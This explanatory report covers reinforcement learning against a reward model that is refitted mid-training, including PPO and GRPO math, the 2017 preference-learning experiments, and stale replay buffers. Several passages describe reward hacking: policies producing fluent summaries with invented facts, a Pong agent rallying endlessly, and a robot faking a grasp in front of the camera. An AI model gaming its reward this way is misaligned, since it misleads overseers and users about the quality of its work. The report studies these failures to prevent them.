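# Policy optimisation against a changing learned reward model

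## What is a learned reward model, and why does it change during training?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system receives a number called the reward after it acts, and training makes the actions that brought high reward more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score, but for many tasks nobody can write down such a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. People can recognise a good result, but it is not clear how to define one in terms of the robot's sensors. Having a person score every action is impractical because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to predict which behaviour people prefer, and used its output as the reward. People then had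 to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

A learned reward model is a network, separate from the policy, that is fitted to data to score answers. In many systems, new data keep arriving during training, and each refit can change the scores. The same answer may score 2 points in the morning and −1 by evening. Researchers call this kind of changing reward "non-stationary". The standard methods of reinforcement learning come from a setting where the reward function is fixed.

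### States, actions and advantages

At each time step $t$, the system is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to the next state. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the model being trained, and it gives a probability to each action in each state. In an Atari game, the state is a few recent screen images and the action is a joystick move. In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many implementations instead treat the whole answer as a single action.

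The policy should earn reward over time and not just at the next step, so the quantity to maximise is the discounted return:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. Language-model training usually sets $\gamma = 1$ because the finished answer is what matters.

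A critic, also called the value function, is a network $V(s)$ that predicts the return from a given state. The advantage compares an action with that prediction:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the critic predicts a return of 3 from a state and an action leads to an expected return of 5, the action has an advantage of +2. Critics and reward models are easy to confuse because both turn behaviour into a number, but the reward model scores what has happened, while the critic predicts the total of the scores still to come. A critic trained on an earlier version of the reward model therefore predicts that version's scores.

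All the methods below build on the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_t\right]$$

The first factor is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the advantage sets the sign and size of the step. Expected return is the sum, over possible histories, of each history's probability times its reward. The gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p\,\nabla \log p$, so the gradient of the sum is also an average over histories and can be estimated by sampling. The log-probability of a history splits into terms from the policy and terms from the environment, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$.

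Computing the policy gradient doesn't require differentiating the game or the reward model. Their outputs enter the calculation as plain numbers, so engineers can swap the reward model in the middle of a run without rewriting anything. But the gradient points towards higher scores under the reward model that was in use when the batch was collected.

Subtracting from the return any number that depends only on the state leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one and the extra terms cancel. This is why a critic can reduce the noise in the gradient without changing its average direction.

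### A2C, TRPO, PPO and GRPO

These four methods are on-policy, meaning that they learn from behaviour the current policy has just produced. (Off-policy methods also learn from stored older behaviour, which carries older rewards with it.)

A2C, short for advantage actor-critic, is the synchronous version of an algorithm from Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its update is

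$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(R_t - V(s_t)\big) + \beta\, \nabla_\theta H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

This is the plain policy gradient with a critic, plus an entropy bonus. $H$ measures how random the policy's choices are, and $\beta$ sets how much extra reward the policy gets for that randomness.

TRPO comes from Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*:

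$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\, A_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta$$

Trust Region Policy Optimization raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage, but limits how far each update can move the policy. It caps the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the old and new policies at $\delta$. This cap approximates an update rule that is proven to improve the policy steadily when the reward is fixed.

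PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, gets a similar effect more cheaply. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio of new to old probability in the TRPO formula, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\right]$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective gives no further credit for making a good action more likely once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, or for making a bad action less likely once it is 0.8 times as likely. With this clipping, the objective averaged 0.82 on seven simulated-robot tasks, compared with −0.39 without it. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

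GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a language model for mathematics. It keeps PPO's clipped objective and drops the critic. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers (64 in that work), and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO also subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from a reference policy, a fixed earlier model. This penalty applies to the policy's total distance from that starting point. A trust region also uses KL divergence, but it limits only the distance covered in one update, so a policy can still move a long way over many small updates.

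### How comparisons become scores

People find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give consistent marks out of ten, so the usual training data for a reward model are pairwise comparisons. In the 2017 work a person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked one. To turn such choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which supposes that the chance of preferring a clip grows exponentially with its total reward:

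$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips, and $\hat r$ is the reward model. Dividing through leaves only the gap between the clips' total rewards. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring clip, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win. For language models, two answers to the same prompt replace the clips.

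Fitting means choosing the parameters of $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all recorded comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \Big[\mu(1) \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big]$$

The label $\mu$ puts all its weight on the preferred clip, or half on each for a tie. Suppose the model gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses clip 1 and 1.31 if they choose clip 2, in which case the next gradient step lowers the model's probability for clip 1. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the better clip is obvious.

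The loss depends only on the gaps between answers' scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state this more precisely in *Helping or Herding?*. For any fitted reward model $r(x,y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the model $r(x,y) + C(x)$ fits equally well, and the constant $C(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt. Reward models trained on absolute ratings can't be shifted freely in this way.

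The data constrain the scale of the scores only loosely. If the comparisons in some region all agree, widening the gaps between scores keeps lowering the loss, so the spread depends on how long the engineers trained the model and how strongly they regularised it.

### The loop

In the 2017 design, three processes run asynchronously. The policy acts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to raise the predicted reward. A person compares pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the new parameters are used to train the policy. The reward model therefore keeps changing while the policy trains on it. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, reduces the loop to two alternating steps, updating the policy and refitting the reward model, and gives the same warning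 that the reward may be non-stationary because training updates it.

The language-model version follows the same basic loop. In the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each iteration draws a prompt, samples two answers from the current policy, collects a preference between them, adds the result to a growing dataset, refits the reward model on the whole dataset and then updates the policy. In the iterative form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the old reward model instead continues training on fresh samples from the policy mixed with 10% historical data, and the reference policy is set to the current policy at the start of each iteration. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates the two kinds of update much more frequently, with a reward-model step before each policy step. In this report, "rounds" means retraining the reward model between separate policy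 runs, and "co-training" means updating it within a single run.

In every version, the reward model determines which behaviour becomes common, and that behaviour determines what the next comparisons are about. *EvoRS* (2026) treats the reward system as something to revise throughout training. It cannot be settled before training begins because each policy update changes the distribution of answers it has to judge.

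### What can change between two reward models

The table uses made-up numbers to compare three summaries of a news article. The old reward model was not trained on any summaries with invented facts, and it gives higher scores to fluent prose. Each of the last three columns shows a possible next reward model.

| Behaviour | Old model | New model: drift | New model: new judgements | New model: refit noise |
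|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Long and accurate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Fluent, with an invented fact | 2.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 | 1.9 |

In the drift column every score has doubled and then gone up by 3. The ranking is the same, and so is the behaviour a policy should aim for. The added 3 has no effect on any predicted preference. The doubling does: the fluent summary's predicted chance of beating the short one rises from 73% to 88%. Drift carries next to no news about what people want, but it can still upset training. A critic that expects scores around 1 will find everything wonderful for a while, and a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient now has half its former weight against the reward. (GRPO's group normalisation would turn both columns into identical advantages.)

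The column for new judgements shows the change that refitting is meant to produce. People have now compared summaries containing invented facts and marked them down, so the summaries that ranked highest now rank lowest. No rescaling of the old scores gives this column, and a method that smoothed the change away would discard the information from the new comparisons. The policy has to unlearn behaviour it was recently rewarded for.

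Noise from refitting a reward model affects the policy in the same way as new judgements would. The two accurate summaries have swapped places because the model was refitted on much the same data and came out differently, although nobody supplied a new opinion about them. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how large this effect can be. They trained one reward model, attached nine more output layers, froze everything underneath and trained the ten layers in parallel on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. On four benchmark sets, the ten scores for a single answer had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2-point lead raises the probability that an answer is preferred from 50% to 88%. Some of the variance is harmless offset, but the gap between the preferred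 and the rejected answer also varied substantially from layer to layer, which an offset cannot explain.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The ten layers share one frozen base and therefore most of their errors, which should make them disagree less. But they were trained on only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may come from their random starting values. Successive refits that begin from the previous parameters, as in DeepSeekMath, should also differ less than ten layers trained from random starting values.

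Noise of this kind is enough to produce a bad policy. In a toy problem with three options, Banerjee and colleagues drew noisy estimates of the true rewards 1,000 times and optimised a policy on each draw. In 39% of cases, the policy did worse than picking an option at random.

A real refit usually mixes drift, new judgements and noise. Comparing old and new scores on a fixed set of answers will expose drift, since a straight line then maps the old scores onto the new ones. Separating new judgements from noise takes more work. One could refit twice on the same data with different random seeds, and trust the reversals in ranking that appear both times.

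### The alternative: a frozen reward model

Engineers could avoid all three kinds of change by keeping the reward model's parameters fixed while the policy trains. The values in the old column of the table then stay the same for the whole run. The visited distribution, which is the mix of states and actions that the current policy produces, still changes.

Suppose that at the start 50% of the policy's summaries are short and accurate, 49% are long and accurate, and 1% are fluent but contain an invented fact. The last kind is too rare to have appeared in the comparisons. We use the column for new judgements as the true reward, which is the standard the reward model is meant to capture. The average score from the frozen model is 0.77, and the average true reward is 1.13. Training favours the fluent summaries with an invented fact because the frozen model scores them highest. Once they make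 up 60% of the output, with the two accurate kinds at 20% each, the frozen model's average has risen to 1.50 and the true average has fallen to −0.14, even though the scores for each kind of summary are unchanged. This is reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward model's score while the true reward stalls or falls. Many papers call it overoptimisation when it is measured.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs on each. The 25 had similar accuracy on held-out data; at the largest of the three sizes, it was 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, give or take 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 candidate summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. When a policy was trained against one reward model, agreement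 among the reward models about its outputs fell as training went on, and it fell most where the KL penalty was weak. The training comparisons had not determined how to score such outputs, so the reward models generalised to them differently.

Christiano and colleagues had already seen this problem in 2017, when a Pong player trained with a reward model fitted only to early comparisons learned to keep the ball in play endlessly without scoring. The problem also occurs in video generation. In *CoRe* (2026), the gap between the reward model's average scores for generated and real clips grew throughout training when the reward model was fixed, but stayed near zero when it was trained along with the generator.

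The case for refitting is strong, but refitting changes the reward while the policy is training on it, and the methods above may not remain stable when that happens. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports that earlier online algorithms improved for some number of batches and then collapsed, until a slight modification of the policy update stopped this, so stability is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. A run that does not collapse may still never settle, because the best policy depends on the reward model and the reward model depends on what the policy has been doing. Whether the two converge, and to what, is therefore a separate question.

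Reward models are refitted to counter reward hacking. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining in rounds reduced it, with the gains levelling off after three rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a newer failure, in which a policy and a reward model adapt too closely to each other without an outside check and collapse into shared shortcuts. It is not clear from these papers whether updating the reward model removes the hacking or mostly changes its form.

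## How did the first large experiments with A2C and TRPO handle a changing reward?

Christiano and colleagues dealt with the changing reward in a few sentences of their 2017 paper. They wrote that any reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise a reward model's scores, but that they preferred methods robust to a changing reward, so they chose policy gradients. The paper contains no proof or experiment that supports the claim of robustness. It cites as a precedent Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), which used TRPO to train policies to imitate an expert, with a reward from a classifier that changed at every step.

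The precedent gives only limited support. Ho and Ermon valued TRPO because it stops noise in the gradient from moving the policy too far, which is just as useful with a fixed reward. They also tried no other policy optimiser against the same classifier, so their success shows that TRPO can cope with a changing reward but not whether other methods would have failed.

Lee and colleagues later explained the choice slightly differently, saying that on-policy algorithms reduce the effects of a changing reward. A2C and TRPO are both on-policy and use policy gradients, so the 2017 results can't show which property matters, if either does.

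### Mostly standard settings

Christiano and colleagues used TRPO for eight simulated-robot tasks and A2C for seven Atari games. In both cases they started from settings that already worked well with ordinary rewards:

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | TRPO | A2C |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Advantage estimate | $\lambda = 0.97$ | 5-step returns |
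| Entropy bonus | 0.01 (0.001 on Swimmer) | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 1 | 0.05 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how far the advantage estimate relies on the critic. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) defines the estimate as

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

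Here $\delta_t$ is the critic's error at one step, which is the reward plus the prediction for the next state, minus the prediction for the current one. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate contains a single reward and relies on the critic's prediction for all later rewards. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the full discounted sum of rewards minus $V(s_t)$. With the 2017 values, each error counts about 3.5% less than the one before it, so an error 30 steps away keeps roughly a third of its weight.

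The 2015 paper had tested such values using TRPO with a fixed reward. Its simulated biped walked best with a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.995 and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. The 2017 settings lie inside both ranges, so they were not adapted to a changing reward.

The A2C settings were just as ordinary. Sixteen copies of the game ran in parallel and the policy updated after every five steps, so each update used 80 steps of play. Each return contained at most five rewards, and the critic estimated the rest. The entropy bonus was also normal practice. Mnih and colleagues had already used one with real game scores to discourage the policy from settling too early on a poor but predictable way of playing.

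Christiano and colleagues adjusted only one algorithm setting, the entropy bonus for TRPO. They explained that TRPO relies on its trust region for exploration, which can leave too little exploration when the reward is changing. A policy that has narrowed to a few actions under one reward may rarely try the actions that score well under the next. They added a bonus of 0.01, or 0.001 on Swimmer, to keep the policy more random.

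They also normalised the reward model's scores to zero mean and a constant standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine where zero lies. For Atari they chose a standard deviation of 0.05, which let them keep the learning rate and entropy bonus they used with real game rewards. An entropy bonus of 0.01 is therefore 1% of the reward's standard deviation on the robot tasks but 20% on the Atari games, so the two bonuses in the table are less alike than they look.

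### Devices that steady the reward model

Most of the new engineering was in the reward model. An untrained reward model gives meaningless scores, and a policy that trains on them may learn behaviours it never unlearns. For Atari, the team therefore collected 500 comparisons of clips from a random policy and trained the reward model on them for 200 passes before the policy began to learn. On the robot tasks, the first quarter of the comparisons used clips from a random policy.

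To reduce noise from refitting, the experiments used the average of three reward models, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. Averaging would cut the standard deviation of this noise by 42% if the three models' errors were independent, but the resamples overlap heavily, so the real reduction must be smaller.

The team normalised each model's output before taking the average. Otherwise, a model whose scores were spread ten times as widely as the others' would largely determine the average. Normalisation also removes drift in the scores, but it preserves the effect of new judgements because it doesn't change the ranking.

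The team also used regularisation to reduce the effect of noise. They held out a fraction $1/e$ of the data, about 37%, to validate each model. They then adjusted an $\ell_2$ penalty, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. A higher ratio is a sign that the model is memorising its data, and a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong. The right strength changes as comparisons accumulate, so it makes sense to adjust the penalty during the run. The penalty probably also limits drift, because it discourages ever wider gaps between scores.

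The Atari reward models were at risk of memorising their labels. Over a run of 50 million steps, the reward model processed about one label for every ten steps of play, or about 5 million in total. There were only 5,500 distinct labels, so it processed each one about 900 times. The Atari reward models also used batch normalisation and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

The remaining two devices control how new judgements enter the reward model. The first is a declining labelling rate. After $T$ frames of an Atari run, the rate was roughly proportional to

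$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

This schedule halves the labelling rate after 5 million frames and cuts it to a tenth of its initial value after 45 million. The robot tasks used the same formula with 2 million in place of 5 million. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model from the start but also needed labels later, when the policy reached states that nobody had judged. The schedule should also make the reward change more slowly late in training, although they do not give this as a reason.

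The second device, which works in the opposite direction, was to train the Atari reward model on only the most recent 3,000 labels, so that new ones kept enough weight as the total grew. A hundred new labels make up 3.3% of this buffer, compared with 1.8% of all 5,500 labels. By the end of a run, the first 2,500 labels had dropped out, including all those from the random policy.

Discarding old labels may do harm that does not show in the policy's own score. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a policy and a reward model together on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, then froze the reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch. They varied how long the first policy practised between rounds of labelling, but kept the number of comparisons constant. More practice improved the first policy but made the second one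 worse. With the longest practice, 8 million steps in total, the comparisons came mostly from good running, and they suspect that the reward model had too little data on how to get from bad running to good.

A buffer of recent labels shifts the data in the same direction. The comparison is loose, though, because McKinney and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and an easy task. They also saw no clear effect of longer practice in small grid worlds.

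Some of the techniques were unnecessary on some games. In the code repository *learning from human preferences*, Rahtz reproduced the A2C experiments with one reward model, a constant labelling rate and dropout as the only regularisation, but kept the normalised reward and the 200 passes of pretraining. The policy still learned to play Pong from synthetic labels and to keep level with other cars in the driving game Enduro from human labels.

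That reproduction can't show how much the missing devices add to reliability. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes a job that had once succeeded on a much simpler task, moving a dot to the centre of a square. When Rahtz re-ran three copies of that job, only one worked.

### How well it worked

Christiano and colleagues removed other clues to the task so that the policy had to depend on the reward model. The robot simulators normally end an episode when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so the team replaced the early ending with a penalty that the policy had to learn about. They also blacked out the score in the Atari games.

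The labels in these experiments came either from human contractors, who typically took three to five seconds per comparison, or from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Both kinds of run could be compared with ordinary training on the true reward.

On the robot tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward on average, but it was less stable and varied more between runs. One would expect this from a changing reward, though a reward model that is merely inaccurate could produce the same pattern. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did significantly better. People labelling Ant clips had instructions to prefer those in which the robot stood upright, and this guidance proved useful.

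Atari was harder, and the results varied from game to game:

| Game | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Synthetic labels matched it or came close, with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest | Synthetic labels came near it, but more slowly |
| Qbert | Synthetic labels came near it slowly; with human labels the policy never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Synthetic labels never matched it, but play improved substantially |
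| Enduro | Human labels beat it, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car |

On Atari, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this could be due to labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and an uneven pace of work, which could concentrate the labels in a narrow part of the game. The uneven pace causes this problem only when labelling and training run at the same time. If the contractors take a long break, the policy keeps changing and nobody labels its new behaviour.

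Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), the DeepMind members of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Learning through human feedback* that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. This is hard to reconcile with the team's paper, which reports Breakout scores of 20 from synthetic labels and 50 with enough of them. They may have meant the runs with human labels.

The human results are also limited evidence because each curve comes from a single run, whereas the synthetic curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. A team member supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah.

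The method could also teach behaviour for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and thought the resulting flip was much less elegant.

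All these results are for the policy that trained alongside the reward model. A good score for that policy doesn't show that the reward model is sound, as the HalfCheetah experiment demonstrates. The reward model only has to guide improvement from the policy's current behaviour at each stage of training.

### Labels gathered only at the start

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In the most informative of these ablations, they gathered every label at the beginning of training, and the policy did poorly. A shortage of labels is an unlikely explanation, because the Atari version of this test had 5,000 labels, compared with 5,500 for the full method.

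Some of these runs produced the Pong player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score. Its rallies repeated the same sequence of shots.

Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to the change in which states the policy visits. The early labels cover an untrained policy's behaviour, so the reward model captures only the part of the true reward that appears in that behaviour. In Pong, an untrained player misses the ball most of the time, so the early clips probably show many lost points and few won. A reward model can learn from them that missing is bad, but it has little evidence that winning a point is better than continuing the rally.

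Leike and colleagues emphasise overprediction more. As the policy keeps exploring, the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations on which it has had no feedback, and some of its estimates are too high. In their account, the Pong player treats hitting the ball back and forth as better than winning or losing the point. A failure to learn about scoring would only make a rally seem as good as a win.

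In Rahtz's reproduction, the reward model for Pong seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the player hit the ball, which suggests how a long rally could earn more reward than winning the point. This bonus helps early in training, because hitting the ball comes before winning points. But if no later comparisons show a won point, the policy can keep collecting the bonus forever. Rahtz's policy received labels throughout training and learned to win.

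New labels can't correct an error the labellers share. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. People preferred those clips, and more comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the mistake. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

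The other ablations changed the form of the feedback and how the team fitted the reward model. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting numerical scores, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much. On Atari, where the team clipped the rewards, neither was consistently better. Single frames were much less informative than clips.

Choosing the clips on which the three reward models disagreed most was meant to save labels, but it made performance worse on some tasks. Rahtz also found in early experiments that training was more likely to succeed with randomly chosen clips.

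The ablation that replaced three reward models with one is harder to interpret because it also switched to random clips, so the fair comparison is with the ablation that changed only the choice of clips. It also measured only the policy trained alongside the reward model, which may miss the benefit of using several models. In a small two-room grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that averaging five reward models made almost no difference to the policy trained alongside them but a large difference to new policies trained on the frozen reward. With a single reward model, nearly half of the new policies did substantially worse than the original, whereas with five they all did at least as well. Single models gave some unvisited states very high scores by accident, and averaging lowered those scores.

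### What the experiments did not test

None of the ablations changed how the policy was optimised. Christiano and colleagues did not run A2C and TRPO on the same task, or train an off-policy method such as DQN on the learned reward. They did not test removing the trust region, the entropy bonus or the reward normalisation, and they did not test the declining labelling rate, the buffer or the pretraining separately. Their reasons for these choices are plausible, but the experiments show only that the choices worked in combination.

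Surprisingly, robot policies trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. The team's first explanation was that the learned reward gives credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to high reward. The conference version of the paper adds that small changes in the relative scale of the rewards or the use of an entropy bonus could also explain the result. The appendix mentions the TRPO entropy bonus only for runs that used the reward model, so the runs on the true reward probably didn't use it. If so, the two sets of runs differed in exploration as well as reward.

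The closest thing to a test of normalisation happened by accident. Rahtz spent a couple of months on training runs that kept failing before tracing the problem to the normalisation of the rewards and of the screen images. The reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences had looked fine throughout. This confirms that a system can fail with an apparently good reward model if its inputs or outputs are badly scaled. Because there were two faults at once, we can't tell how much the reward normalisation contributed.

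The method spread without those tests. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* announced RL-Teacher, a small open-source package with a reward model that engineers could plug into any agent. The package included PPO as one of three ready-made algorithms. Lee and colleagues used a PPO version of the method as a baseline in their benchmark and called it PrefPPO.

Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, counts the 2017 work among the early breakthrough experiments in learning from human feedback. In its basic language-model pipeline, engineers collect the comparisons and train the reward model before they optimise the policy. The same order produced the endless Pong rallies, although the Pong player started untrained, whereas the language model can already follow users' questions when it starts.

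## What goes stale when the reward model is updated?

Updating the reward model changes its scores immediately, but much of the rest of the system still reflects the old ones. In off-policy methods, the replay buffer contains rewards from the old model. The critic still predicts returns based on those rewards, and the network weights and optimiser state carry the effects of thousands of updates towards the old target.

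### Stored experience

Off-policy methods save experience in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. Each entry, called a transition, holds a state, an action, the next state and usually the reward. DQN (deep Q-network), an off-policy method for Atari games, learns a critic $Q(s,a)$ and mostly takes the action with the highest value. SAC (soft actor-critic), a common choice for simulated robots, trains a separate policy to pick actions that its critic rates highly, with extra reward for randomness. Both fit the critic to a target of the form

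$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, \bar V(s_{t+1})$$

where $\bar V$ is the value of the next state according to a delayed copy of the critic.

If the buffer saves $r_t$, each saved reward comes from the reward model in use at the time, so after an update the critic learns from a mixture of old and new scores. For the news summaries in the earlier table, refitting on new judgements lowers the score of the fluent summary with an invented fact from 2.0 to −1.0 and raises the score of the short accurate one from 1.0 to 1.5. If 80% of the stored examples of each kind predate the refit, their average rewards are 1.4 and 1.1, so the critic still learns a higher value for the summary with the invented fact. The order reverses only when the share of old examples falls below about 71%, which takes about 286,000 steps of new experience in a full buffer of a million steps.

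A new reward model changes only the score of a stored transition. The state, the action and what happened next remain true, so engineers can recompute the score. Recomputing the score would not work if the environment had changed, because the stored transitions would record outcomes that no longer occur. For such cases, *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) proposes changing how often the method draws each old transition. On four simulated-robot benchmarks, this improved off-policy algorithms by 11.5% over the best existing replay methods.

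*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) rescored the whole buffer with the new reward model after every refit. The policy first explores for 10,000 steps with a curiosity reward, which is higher for states far from those already visited. The method then repeats the usual cycle of comparisons, refitting and policy training, with the rescoring done before SAC continues. On the simulated walking and running tasks, a cycle lasted 20,000 time steps. The first rescoring also removes the curiosity rewards, which are unrelated to the task.

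Lee and colleagues tested the method with and without rescoring on Quadruped-walk, a walking task for a four-legged robot, using 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per version. Rescoring improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. This is direct evidence that stale rewards hurt an off-policy method, but it comes from only one task.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had already solved the problem differently for DQN in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their buffer stores no rewards, and the current reward model scores each batch when the algorithm draws it. Because they kept the reward model fixed for 100,000 steps between refits, rescoring the buffer after each refit would have given the same rewards.

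The choice between rescoring the whole buffer and scoring transitions as they are drawn therefore depends mostly on how much computation each needs. DQN drew 32 transitions every four steps, or 800,000 between refits, from a buffer of a million, so the two approaches need a similar number of reward computations. SAC in PEBBLE used batches of 1,024. At one gradient step per time step, it would draw about 20 million transitions in a cycle of 20,000 steps, so rescoring the buffer takes much less computation unless the buffer is nearly that large. But if the reward model changed at every step, scoring transitions as they are drawn would be the only practical option.

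Neither approach necessarily refreshes everything in the buffer. Ibarz and colleagues used prioritised replay, which draws a transition more often if the critic's prediction for it was badly wrong. The algorithm computes this priority only when it adds or draws the transition. After a refit, a transition whose reward has changed a lot can therefore keep a low priority and go undrawn for a long time. Recomputing the priorities too would require running the critic over the whole buffer.

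### Is on-policy learning necessary?

Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradients for their robustness to a changing reward. Ibarz and colleagues compared their own DQN scores with Christiano and colleagues' 2017 scores on the six games common to both papers. Both sets of scores came from training with synthetic labels and no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues call the 2017 algorithm A3C, which is the asynchronous algorithm that A2C is based on.

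| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

DQN scores far higher on Enduro and Breakout, A3C scores far higher on BeamRider, and the better method on Qbert depends on the number of labels. DQN scored lower on BeamRider and Qbert when it had twice as many labels, which suggests that differences of a few thousand points on these games may be due to chance.

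The zero on Enduro probably has little to do with the changing reward, since A2C did poorly on that game even when the reward was fixed.

The two sets of experiments differed in many other ways. Unlike the 2017 team, Ibarz and colleagues used one reward model instead of averaging three, chose clips at random instead of by disagreement, kept every label instead of only the latest 3,000, and added further regularisation. The number of labels also differed. The table shows that an off-policy method can learn from a changing reward about as well as an on-policy one, but it can't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

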